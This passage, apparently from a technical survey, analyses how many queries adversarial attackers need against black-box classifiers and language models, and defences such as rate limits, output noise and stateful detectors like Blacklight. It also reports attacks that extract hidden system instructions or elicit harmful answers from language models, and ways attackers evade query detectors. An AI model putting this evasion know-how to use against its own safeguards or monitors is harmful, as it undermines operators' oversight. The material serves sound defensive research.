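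The logarithm makes the guarantee weak. If one fixed rule succeeds against a quarter of the possible classifiers, the bound is two queries. A guarantee against 10,000 queries requires P to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The bound from the counting argument can be far below the true number of queries, as in the earlier example of a filter with one flaw among 2²⁰ alterations. A fixed guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the bound for a 99% chance of success is 20 queries, but the attacker actually needs about 1.04 million. The bound is so low because it allows for each answer to halve the remaining possibilities, while an answer of "blocked" eliminates only one. Proving a larger bound would require accounting for how little the attacker learns from each answer.

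Perturbations that transfer from one model to another, like those Zhang and colleagues used against commercial models, are a more serious problem. If one fixed rule works against most models trained for a task, P is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

### A bound that grows with accuracy

Głuch and Urbanke turn the theorem into a formula that uses the classifier's ordinary error rate δ. It has three conditions:

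- With probability at least 99%, training produces a classifier with an error rate of at most δ.
- With probability at least 99%, a white-box attacker could cause errors on at least a share η of inputs.
- At every point within ε of a possible input, the probability that the trained classifier errs there is at most Cδ, for some constant C.

The query complexity is then at least

$$\log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta}.$$

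For any fixed rule p, the last condition implies that each altered input p(x) has at most a Cδ chance of landing where the classifier errs, so the rule's error rate, averaged over all possible trainings, is at most Cδ. The rule can succeed only if its error rate is at least η/2, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most 2Cδ/η. This bounds P, and the counting argument then gives the lower bound on the number of queries. The factor of 3 instead of 2 allows for the small chance that training violates one of the first two conditions.

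The table uses η = 0.5 and C = 1.

| Ordinary error rate δ | Lower bound on queries |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 7.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 17.3 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 63.9 |

An error rate of one in a thousand therefore protects against an attacker with 7 queries, and an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ protects against one with 63. Each halving of the error rate protects against one more query. To protect against 10,000 queries, the owner would need an error rate of about 10⁻³⁰¹¹.

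These figures are also close to the best case, because C = 1 means that the classifier is equally likely to err at every point near the data. If some points are 100 times as likely to cause errors, the bound for δ = 10⁻³ falls from 7.4 to 0.7. If training always leaves the same weak spot, Cδ is 1 and the bound disappears. An attacker who is satisfied with errors on 1% of inputs also needs fewer queries. Repeating the proof for this case gives a bound of 3.2 at δ = 10⁻³.

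Głuch and Urbanke present the formula as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, because under a query limit the guarantee improves as the error rate falls. The formula's guarantee does improve, but far too slowly to protect a service that answers thousands of queries.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. Its mistakes depend on where the examples happen to lie, so an attacker who finds mistakes in one region learns little about mistakes far away. Głuch and Urbanke use this to prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set.

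In their task, inputs lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class, a distance z apart. Each segment has length m and holds about m training points, so neighbouring points are on average 1 apart, but some gaps are much longer. An input in the middle of a long gap may be closer to a training point on the other segment, and the classifier then gets it wrong. With perturbations of size z/10, an attacker can exploit gaps longer than about 1.8z. Distant gaps are independent, so the attacker has to search the segments piece by piece, which takes on the order of m queries. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that something similar holds in higher dimensions.

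The proof covers attackers who want a share 1 − λ of the white-box error rate, where λ depends on z and may be small. It does not cover attackers who want only half, because an attacker can sometimes reach half without any queries by pushing every input straight towards the other segment. For z = 2 and large m, this causes errors on about 2.3% of inputs, while a white-box attacker can cause errors on at most about 3.2%. The query complexity in that case is therefore zero by the original definition. The bound of order m applies only to errors beyond those an attacker can cause without queries.

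An attacker with one particular input can also perturb it and check with a single query whether the perturbation works, however many training points the classifier stores.

High query complexity does not make a classifier safe in absolute terms either. Głuch and Urbanke compare nearest neighbours with a straight line fitted to the same data as a boundary. An attacker can locate the line with two binary searches, whatever the size of the training set. But a support vector machine places the line as far as possible from both classes, which here means halfway between the segments. No perturbation of size z/10 could then cause an error, so the query complexity is zero.

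### Quadratic networks on concentric spheres

The other detailed example uses points in d dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer that squares its neurons' values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin. The network misclassifies points where the ellipsoid cuts through one of the spheres.

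Głuch and Urbanke cite 2018 experiments with d = 500 and a million training examples, which are the source of the last row in the table above. The trained network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but perturbations of size 0.18 could cause errors on half of the inputs. Random testing would almost certainly never find an error in such a network, but the formula guarantees safety against only 63 queries if C is 1.

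For a less accurate network with an error rate of 1%, they argue for a bound of order d. They prove it for a simplified model in which the errors fill a single round cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction. The perturbation size is about 2.3/√d, or 0.10 for d = 500, which is enough to move half of that sphere's points into the cap. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a fixed rule that pushes points towards one cap is a poor attack on almost every other cap. The chance that a fixed rule works well against a random cap shrinks exponentially with d, and the counting argument then gives a bound of order d. As with nearest neighbours, the proof covers only attackers who aim for nearly all of the white-box error rate.

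For the single cap, they also give an attack that needs only order d queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres, keeps the ones the network misclassifies, and averages them. These points all lie in the cap, so they share a component along its axis, while their other components mostly cancel. Their average therefore lies roughly along the axis, and the attacker pushes every input in that direction.

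A real ellipsoid produces a more complicated error region, and the argument for it depends on further assumptions:

| Error region | Lower bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One random cap | Order d | Proved, for nearly all of the white-box error rate |
| k independent random caps | Order d | Depends on an unproved "cap conjecture" |
| k caps in a given arrangement, randomly rotated | Order d/k | Depends on the same conjecture |
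| The trained network's errors | Order d | Also assumes that these errors are at least as hard to find as the caps |

If there are as many caps as dimensions, the bound in the third row no longer grows with d. Głuch and Urbanke also expect an attack with order d² queries to succeed against the real network, because about d² numbers fully describe an ellipsoid.

At an error rate of 1%, a white-box attacker needs perturbations of order only 1/d, whereas the bound applies to perturbations of order 1/√d. If the conjectures hold, limiting queries therefore extends protection to perturbations larger by a factor of order √d, which is about 22 for d = 500.

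### Adding randomness to any classifier

Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks get their randomness from the training data. An owner can also add some deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke restate a 2019 result of theirs as a universal defence, which turns any accurate classifier into one with a query bound. It combines randomized smoothing with random partitions, which divide the space of inputs into cells at random places. The new classifier's error rate is at most twice the original's. If the classes are at least ε apart and the attacker's perturbations have size at most ε′, the query complexity is at least of order

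$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon'}.$$

A grid shows how an expression like this can arise. Suppose the cells are cubes in a randomly shifted grid, and the distance between opposite corners of each cube is ε, so each side has length ε/√d. An attacker who moves an input by ε′ along one axis crosses a wall with probability √d·ε′/ε, so a crossing takes ε/(√d·ε′) attempts on average.

The factor √d makes the bound useless for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has √d = 388. If the classes are at least 10 apart in ℓ2 distance and we ignore the bound's unspecified constant, the bound for a perturbation of size 0.5 is 0.05 queries, which guarantees nothing. The bound reaches one query only when the perturbation is below 0.026, nearly 400 times smaller than the gap between the classes. The smallest possible change to a stored image, one pixel value altered by one level, has size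 1/255, and the bound for it is only 6.6 queries. A guarantee against 10,000 queries would therefore apply only to changes too small for an image file to record.

Głuch and Urbanke hoped for a defence of this general kind whose bound grows exponentially with d. They write that such a defence would arguably solve adversarial robustness.

### Attackers who never miss

Głuch and Urbanke's attacker can miss half of the vulnerable inputs and still succeed. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a perfect attacker, who receives a list of inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. An outside auditor who wants to certify a model by queries alone has a similar task, because both must use queries to determine whether an adversarial example exists.

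The number of queries can depend entirely on the shape of the permitted set. Suppose a classifier divides the plane along an unknown straight line. Under the ℓ1 norm, the permitted set is a diamond around the input. Any line that separates part of the diamond from its centre also separates at least one corner, so querying the input and the four corners is enough to tell whether an adversarial example exists. Under the ℓ2 norm, the permitted set is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because the line could always cut off a sliver between the points already tried.

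Allowing a small tolerance makes the disc practical to check. The auditor must still detect every adversarial example within radius 1, but may also report one slightly outside it. Eight queries around the input are enough with a tolerance of 10%, and 23 are enough with a tolerance of 1%. This approach fails for some simple classifiers. If a classifier gives class B at one hidden point and class A everywhere else, no finite list of queries can rule out an adversarial example. The flawed filter poses the same problem, but with a million possible alterations instead of infinitely many.

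Ashtiani and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which learning a robust classifier takes only slightly more training examples than ordinary learning. There must be a perfect attacker who makes only a fixed number of queries per input, all within the permitted perturbations. Some classifier of the chosen type must make no errors even under attack, and a few examples must be enough to reconstruct a classifier of that type.

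The proof adds the attacker's queries to the training set. Let h be the robust classifier that supplies the correct labels, and let ĥ be a new classifier that agrees with h on every training input and on every query the attacker would make when attacking h. An attacker targeting ĥ then makes the same queries, gets the same answers, and finds no adversarial examples. A perfect attacker finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so ĥ has none at the training inputs. The learner therefore only has to fit a somewhat longer list of labelled points.

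The theorem also implies a kind of query bound. If robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, no attacker can be perfect with a fixed number of queries per input. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, the difficulty of robust learning may matter less in practice. But an attacker that misses a single adversarial example is already imperfect, and a criminal who needs only one altered file to pass can succeed with an imperfect attack. The number of queries a perfect attacker needs per input might also grow only very slowly with the length of the list. This guarantee is therefore much weaker than Głuch and Urbanke's, although it covers far more kinds of classifier.

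### Recovering a network from its outputs

An attacker can provably copy some models with a modest number of queries. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that builds a close copy of any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, using queries and no training data. The number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and the required accuracy.

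The two-neuron network from the discussion of interval bounds shows the basic idea:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

With x₂ fixed at 1, the output stays flat as x₁ increases to −1, falls with slope −0.5 until x₁ = 1, and then rises with slope 0.5. One neuron switches on at each bend. At any point on a straight piece, three queries give the output and its slopes in x₁ and x₂. These slopes are (0, 0) on the first piece, (−0.5, −0.5) on the second and (0.5, −1.5) on the third. The differences between neighbouring pieces, (−0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1), are the two neurons' contributions. An attacker who knows there are two neurons and happens to probe all three pieces recovers the whole network with nine queries.

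A large network can have bends so close together that the attacker overlooks them. Chen and colleagues give the example of three neurons whose outputs cancel everywhere except on an interval of width w, where they form a small bump. Finding the bump can take on the order of 1/w queries. They prove that such cancellation happens only among groups of very similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can approximate each group. Their algorithm therefore does not need to find every bend.

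The result limits what the owner of such a network could prove, but it does not directly contradict the bounds above. The algorithm needs the network's numerical output, which carries far more information than a class label. The copy is also accurate only on average, for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so it may miss a narrow bump in the network's output where an adversarial example could lie. Chen and colleagues suggest that lower bounds on queries could help a service decide how many to allow each user, and that adding noise to its answers might make copying provably hard.

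### Limiting computing power instead of queries

Cryptography usually assumes a limit on an attacker's computing power rather than on their number of queries. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible key, but nobody can do this in practice. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct a task for which a classifier can have the same kind of protection.

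The construction starts with any task whose classifier is accurate but vulnerable, and attaches a digital signature to every input. The classifier first checks the signature and rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input must therefore forge a new signature, which is computationally infeasible. Each input also carries the public key for checking its signature, so the attacker might try to substitute their own key. To prevent this, the construction encodes the key with an error-correcting code, so that switching to another valid key would require more changes than the perturbation limit allows.

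An attacker with unlimited computing power can still find an adversarial example for the original classifier and try every possible signature until one matches. So adversarial examples exist, but no practical attacker can produce them. In another version, the classifier cannot reject inputs and must choose between two classes. Practical attackers then cause almost no errors, while an unlimited attacker causes errors about half the time.

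This guarantee allows any number of queries that the attacker has time to make, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's allows any amount of computation. This guarantee also depends on an unproved assumption, which Garg and colleagues show is unavoidable. Whenever efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against a classifier in this way, certain problems in the class NP must be hard to solve on average. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP.

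The construction works because the task's inputs are already signed, unlike ordinary photographs and messages. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can protect practical tasks such as image classification.

Głuch and Urbanke also distinguish their work from papers by Bubeck and colleagues, who limit the learner's computing power rather than the attacker's. Those papers construct tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient learning algorithm can find one. Głuch and Urbanke argue that a query limit might still provide protection in such cases, because the classifier's owner would not need to find one that withstands every attacker.

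### Linear sketches

Much tighter query bounds exist for a simpler system called a linear sketch. A fixed matrix compresses an input of n numbers to k numbers, and a responder uses these to estimate the input's ℓ2 norm. The attacker chooses inputs and sees the estimates, but not the matrix. Because k is smaller than n, some inputs with very different norms compress to the same k numbers. Inputs that cause errors therefore always exist, and the attacker has to find them.

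If the attacker must choose all the inputs in advance, a random matrix can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with k. Adaptive attackers, who use earlier answers to choose later inputs, need far fewer queries to succeed. A system can withstand about k adaptive queries by using a fresh part of the sketch for each one. Defences based on differential privacy or random subsampling raise this to about k², because they limit how much each answer reveals.

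Cohen and Stemmer (2026) prove in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that no defence can withstand many more queries than the known ones. For a fixed level of accuracy, their attack needs on the order of k² log k queries, which is within logarithmic factors of the number the known defences can withstand. The attack works for every matrix with n greater than 40k and, with probability at least 90%, produces a run of queries in which nearly half of the answers are wrong.

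Each query in the attack combines a signal of varying strength with random noise. A responder has to separate the two to answer accurately, so its answers are slightly correlated with the noise in certain hidden directions. The attacker measures this correlation over many queries, then increases the noise in those directions. After enough rounds, the compressed input no longer contains enough information to tell a strong signal from a weak one.

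The known bounds are further apart when the estimates must be very accurate. For a relative error of α, the attack needs about α²k² queries when k is large, but the older defences are guaranteed to withstand only about α⁴k². With α = 0.1 and k = 100,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these figures are 100 million and one million. Cohen and Stemmer close most of this gap when k is at least about 1/α⁴, or 10,000 in this example, by showing that a responder that keeps a record of earlier queries can withstand about α²k² queries.

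The attack succeeds even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the matrix and the attack algorithm, and changes its method after every query. The responder lacks only the part of the current input that the compression discarded. So an owner who keeps the same compressed representation cannot avoid the k² limit by repeatedly retraining the part of the system that reads it.

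## Limiting and detecting queries to a deployed service

Proven query bounds are too small to protect an ordinary image or text service, or they apply only to special systems. An operator can still make attacks harder by capping the number of queries, revealing less in each answer, adding random noise, or watching for sequences of queries that look like a search for an adversarial input. None of these measures is proven to work against every attacker, so the evidence for them comes mostly from tests against known attacks.

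### Rate limits and repeated attempts

A rate limit caps how many queries a user may send in a given period. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in q tries is

$$1-(1-p)^q.$$

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1 in 10,000, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. To keep the total chance below 1%, the operator could allow only 100 tries in total. A limit of 100 tries per day would not be enough, because an attacker could make 10,000 tries in 100 days.

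The tries may not be independent. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed input achieves nothing, but repetition may work against a language model, which picks its words partly at random. An attacker who learns from each answer does better than the formula predicts, because p, the chance that a try succeeds, rises with every try. Showing that p is small also takes many tests. If 30,000 attempts all fail, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 10,000 for attempts of that kind.

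Each answer from an image classifier gives an attacker a lot of information. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on undefended classifiers and counted the queries. A targeted attack must make the classifier output one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack can settle for any wrong class.

| Attack | Answer it uses | Goal | Average queries, CIFAR-10 | Average queries, ImageNet |
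|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Scores | Untargeted | 390 | 346 |
| SurFree | Class only | Untargeted | 167 | 645 |
| Boundary | Class only | Untargeted | 605 | 6,468 |
| NES | Scores | Targeted | 707 | 14,324 |
| HSJA | Class only | Targeted | 1,246 | 13,237 |
| QEBA | Class only | Targeted | 2,620 | 15,425 |

A cap of 1,000 queries would stop most of the targeted attacks on ImageNet but not Square or SurFree. On some CIFAR-10 images, Square and QEBA needed fewer than ten queries, and no usable service could set its cap that low.

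### Less detailed answers

An operator can return only the predicted class, without the class scores. By the counting argument behind Głuch and Urbanke's bounds, a yes-or-no answer lets an attacker distinguish only two cases, while a list of 1,000 16-bit scores could in principle distinguish 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested the NES attack with and without scores. On CIFAR-10, the median number of queries rose from 1,961 with scores to 6,447 without them. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, and without them fewer than half of the attacks finished within 100,000 queries.

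*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes truncating scores or adding noise to them as an easy defence against score-based attacks. But an attacker can switch to a method that needs only the predicted class, such as HSJA. In the table above, HSJA needs slightly fewer queries on ImageNet than NES does with scores, although the two attacks use different norms to measure perturbations. Withholding scores therefore disables some attacks but may not make the best available attack much slower.

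### Random noise

Many attacks compare the answers to two nearly identical inputs to learn which direction lowers the correct class's score. The attacker moves the input x by a small random step μu and estimates the slope as

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u)-f(x)}{\mu}.$$

An operator can disturb an attacker's comparison of outputs for nearby inputs by adding fresh noise to every input before classifying it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on the number of queries a particular kind of attack then needs to converge. The bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and μ is the size of the attacker's step. Compared with no noise, noise equal to the step raises the bound nearly sixfold, and noise five times as large raises it about 65-fold. An attacker may need fewer queries than the bound, so it does not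 give the operator a guarantee.

The attacker can also take larger steps. When the noise and the step were both 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed. But larger steps make the slope estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, a 2021 paper that tested eight attacks, reports that even small noise neutralises most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work of this kind overestimated the protection because it left out attackers who adjust their step. More noise protects better but reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

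An attacker can average out the noise by repeating queries. Suppose the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, and the attacker wants to detect a difference of 0.001 between two inputs. The attacker needs about 800 answers for each input to make that difference stand out by two standard deviations. One answer for each input is enough to detect a difference of 0.1. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that noise of at most 0.01 can stop attackers with a million queries, but this depends on how small a difference the attack needs to detect.

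Qin and colleagues point out that the vote in randomized smoothing also averages out noise, which can let an attacker estimate the slope more accurately.

### Blacklight

Stateful detection uses the similarity between an attacker's queries. A search for a small perturbation usually involves many slightly different versions of one image, while ordinary customers rarely send near-duplicates. The Blacklight system checks each new image as follows:

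1. It sorts pixel values into bins 50 levels wide, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, or 50 for large images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret random value and computes a hash, a number that nobody can feasibly convert back into the run.
4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
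5. It rejects the image if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 hashes. Two versions of an image therefore have nearly identical fingerprints. Searching fingerprints is also fast. Blacklight checks 100,000 of them in a few milliseconds, whereas comparing one ImageNet image directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

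Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

| Attack | Attack queries flagged | Average queries before detection |
|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 97.6% | 3 |
| NES, class only | 95.2% | 6 |
| Boundary | 94.9% | 48 |
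| ECO | 99.9% | 2 |
| HSJA | 98.3% | 7 |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner also detected the attacks on CIFAR-10, but it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries and relied on banning the account. Attackers who kept querying succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. To stop a persistent attacker, a detector has to reject most of the attack's queries.

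### Query provenance analysis

Blacklight looks for one close match. Query provenance analysis, the system that Li, Zhang and colleagues developed, examines how a whole group of queries fits together:

1. It computes hashes for each new image and measures similarity as the share of hashes that two images have in common.
2. It links the new image to the most similar earlier one, unless their similarity is below a threshold set from 1,000 ordinary images. The links gradually form separate graphs.
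3. It adds up the similarities along all the links in each graph to get an anomaly score.
4. It applies Grubbs's test, a standard statistical test for outliers, to find graphs with unusually high scores.
5. It passes outlying graphs with more than 15 images to a small neural network, which judges whether their shape looks like an attack. Attack graphs tend to spread out around one image, then move to another and spread out again.
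6. It rejects queries that belong to the graphs it has identified as attacks.

Adding the similarities separates a long search from a chance resemblance. Two holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.95, while a hundred queries linked at a similarity of only 0.3 score 29.7.

The neural network is necessary because Grubbs's outlier test alone flags too many ordinary queries. The test assumes that normal scores follow a bell curve, but most ordinary images have no links at all. In tests with the HSJA attack, removing the network raised the share of ordinary queries flagged from 0% to 5.29%.

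The system flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of ordinary ones across six attacks and four datasets, with attacks making up 1% of the traffic. Blacklight flagged 71% of attack queries in the same tests, but it detected attacks sooner, after about five queries rather than about 20. Both systems can therefore miss an attack that succeeds within its first few queries.

Detection rates also depend heavily on the version of the attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted Boundary attack on ImageNet and found that Blacklight flagged only 3% of queries. Blacklight's developers had reported 94.9% for a targeted version. An operator therefore needs to know the attack and its goal to interpret a detection rate.

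### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.04%, the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare attacks are. In a million queries of which 1% are attacks, the reported rates give about 9,600 correct alarms and 400 false ones. If only ten of the queries are attacks, there are about ten correct alarms and still 400 false ones. Rejecting a single query barely inconveniences a legitimate customer, but when attacks are this rare, an operator who bans accounts after one alarm would mostly ban innocent people.

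Some customers also send similar images for legitimate reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted frames from 100 videos of faces, each as a separate query. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, and query provenance analysis flagged 0.23%.

Lee and colleagues reduce such false alarms by also checking how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the scores of those queries depend on one another. The researchers expect the scores of ordinary surveillance frames to be independent, although this may not hold for a scene that changes slowly. They report a detection rate of up to 100% with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 42% for other detectors. These rates describe whole sequences of queries, so they are not comparable with the 0.04% of individual queries above.

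An attacker modifying malware can't add 0.05 to a function call, and must instead add or replace whole features while keeping the program working. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, found that detectors based on query similarity were much less effective in this setting. Their own system combines several warning signs, including unusual combinations of features and how many features recent queries share. They report that it reduced the success of query attacks on Android and Windows malware classifiers by more than 80%.

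Attackers who adapt to a detector succeeded in most tests against Blacklight and in about 4% of tests against query provenance analysis.

### The proved trade-off

A stricter similarity threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves two limits on how well a detector can catch attacks while avoiding false alarms.

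The first concerns a simplified detector that rounds each of an image's d numbers to the nearest whole number and flags an image that rounds to the same result as an earlier one. Each natural image belongs to its own cell of this grid, and a false alarm occurs when it lands in another. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β, measured in cell widths. The detector misses the query if the noise pushes any of the d numbers into a neighbouring cell. With a false alarm rate of a, the detection rate is at most

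$$1-\left[1-\left(2\Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)-1\right)^d\right](1-a).$$

Hooda and colleagues print a weaker formula. In place of the expression in square brackets, they use (2 − 2Φ(1/(2β)))^d, which is the chance that the noise pushes all d numbers far enough at once. Their inequality is still true, but for an image it only says that detection cannot exceed about 100%. The corrected version gives these limits for a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and 0.1% false alarms:

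| Noise β, in cell widths | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.100 | 99.8% |
| 0.125 | 82.3% |
| 0.167 | 0.1% |

Allowing ten times as many false alarms raises the middle figure only from 82.3% to 82.5%. In this model, the size of the attacker's noise matters far more than the false alarm rate.

The second theorem covers more general detectors, which convert each image into a list of features and flag two images if their features are close. Suppose this conversion stretches distances by a factor between K_L and K_U, and natural images are M apart on average. To keep false alarms at a, the detector cannot set its threshold above K_U·M/(1 − a), because too many pairs of natural images would then count as similar. An attack query whose perturbation is longer than the threshold divided by K_L always escapes. Detection is therefore at most

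$$\Pr\left[\|\delta\|\le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-a}\right].$$

This limit is correct but very loose. It falls noticeably below 100% only if the length of the attacker's noise is at least about the distance between two unrelated images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 0.55, whereas two images that differ by just 0.1 in every value are 5.5 apart.

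Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on up to a million images from each of two datasets. Higher detection rates always came with more false alarms, and noisier attack queries worsened this trade-off. Both detectors performed poorly on ImageNet once the noise exceeded 0.01. But noisier queries also gave the attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move in, so avoiding detection made the attack less effective.

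The theorem's false alarm rate also applies to a single pair of images, but a deployed detector compares each query with every stored image. If two unrelated images have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a new image has a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of a million stored images, and a nearly 10% chance with 100 million.

### Information leaked by language models

The amount of detail in each answer also matters for language models. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks aimed to extract the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget.

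Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. An operator can therefore slow these particular attacks considerably by hiding the probabilities and the reasoning.

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim a lower bound for every attacker. Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, ε the permitted chance of failure, and I the mutual information between one reply and T, which is the average number of bits that the reply reveals about T. They state that the number of queries N satisfies

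$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

A simple case contradicts the formula. Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model's reply always states it correctly. Then I is 1 bit and one query is enough for any ε, but the formula requires about ten queries at ε = 0.001.

The error is in how the proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of a wrong guess with the information available. For a yes-or-no target, the inequality gives

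$$N\cdot I \ \ge\ H(T)-h(\varepsilon),$$

where H(T) is the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits and h(ε) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. In the example, H(T) is 1 and h(0.001) is about 0.011, so N must be at least 0.989, which one query satisfies. The proof notes that h(ε) is less than log₂(1/ε), which is true, and concludes that N·I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But putting the larger number into the inequality only shows that N·I is more than 1 − 10 = −9. Since a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit, Fano's inequality can never require N·I to exceed 1.

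The formula can hold when the target is one of many possible strings. For K equally likely strings, Fano's inequality gives

$$N\cdot I \ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1.$$

A hidden string of 20 characters, each with 64 possibilities, contains 120 bits. If each reply reveals at most one bit about the string, an attacker needs at least 119 queries for ε = 0.001. However, even for attacks that extract text, Kaneko and Baldwin measure how much a reply reveals about a yes-or-no target, whether the attack succeeded. The minimum number of queries they plot is therefore not proved for any of their three tasks.

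### What sequential testing supports

When each reply gives noisy evidence about a fixed yes-or-no fact, an attacker can use a sequential test, adding up the evidence and stopping when the odds in favour of one answer reach (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the accepted probability of error. This takes roughly log₂(1/ε)/D queries on average, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence in bits that one reply gives for the true answer.

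If each reply is correct 75% of the time, independently of the others, D is 0.79 bits and I is 0.19. For ε = 0.001, the attacker can stop when one answer leads the other by seven replies, which takes about 14 queries on average. No test this accurate can average fewer than about 12.5 queries. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives 53 queries because it divides by I instead of D. Their appendix uses the symbol I for the average evidence, which obscures the difference between I and D.

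Obtaining a harmful answer is usually a different problem, because the attacker is looking for a request that works and can see when one does. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs about ln(1/ε)/p tries to reduce the chance of failure to ε. For p = 0.001 and ε = 0.001, that is about 6,900 tries. To set a query limit, an operator needs an estimate of p, which the leaked bits do not provide.

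For all seven models, the number of queries needed by attacks that adapted to earlier replies was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Attacks that only reworded a fixed request showed no such pattern. These results cover only the attacks tested, and a better attack could need fewer queries for the same leakage.

### What a query count misses

An attacker can split queries among several accounts. With a limit of 100 queries per account and a success rate of 1 in 10,000 per query, one account has a 1% chance of success, and 100 accounts together have a 63% chance. Blacklight, query provenance analysis and MalProtect therefore compare queries from all users. Per-account limits still make attacks harder if accounts are hard to obtain. Hooda and colleagues cite SEAT, a model-theft detector that can force an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model.

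An attacker can also prepare the perturbation on another model and send only the finished input, which leaves a detector that looks for similar queries with nothing to compare it with. In 2020, Li, Shan and colleagues considered such transferred attacks much less successful than query attacks, and suggested countering them with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 transferred attacks on commercial models often succeeded. Rashid and Such argue that rate limits make it harder to train a copy of a service's model from its answers, but an attacker who starts from a suitable public model doesn't need those answers.

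If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, the attacker can run any number of queries on their own computer. The operator's log then contains no queries until the attacker sends the finished input, and it never contains any if the attacker only needs the model's output.

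## Certificates and query limits for language models

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a token of text either changes or stays the same. A certified radius for text, unlike one for images, therefore counts edits, and its meaning depends on which edits the certificate covers.

### What a radius counts

The simplest certificates compare two texts position by position and count the substitutions. They cover replacing "good" with "fine", but not adding "please" to the start of a sentence, because that shifts every later word by one place. Certificates based on edit distance can cover both changes. Edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, so adding "please" counts as one edit. A third kind covers only a suffix, which is text an attacker adds after a request.

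The changes a certificate covers also depend on whether its radius is measured in characters or tokens. A radius of four characters covers most misspellings of a word, but not the replacement of a six-letter word with a completely different one. A radius of four tokens covers both if they change no more than four tokens.

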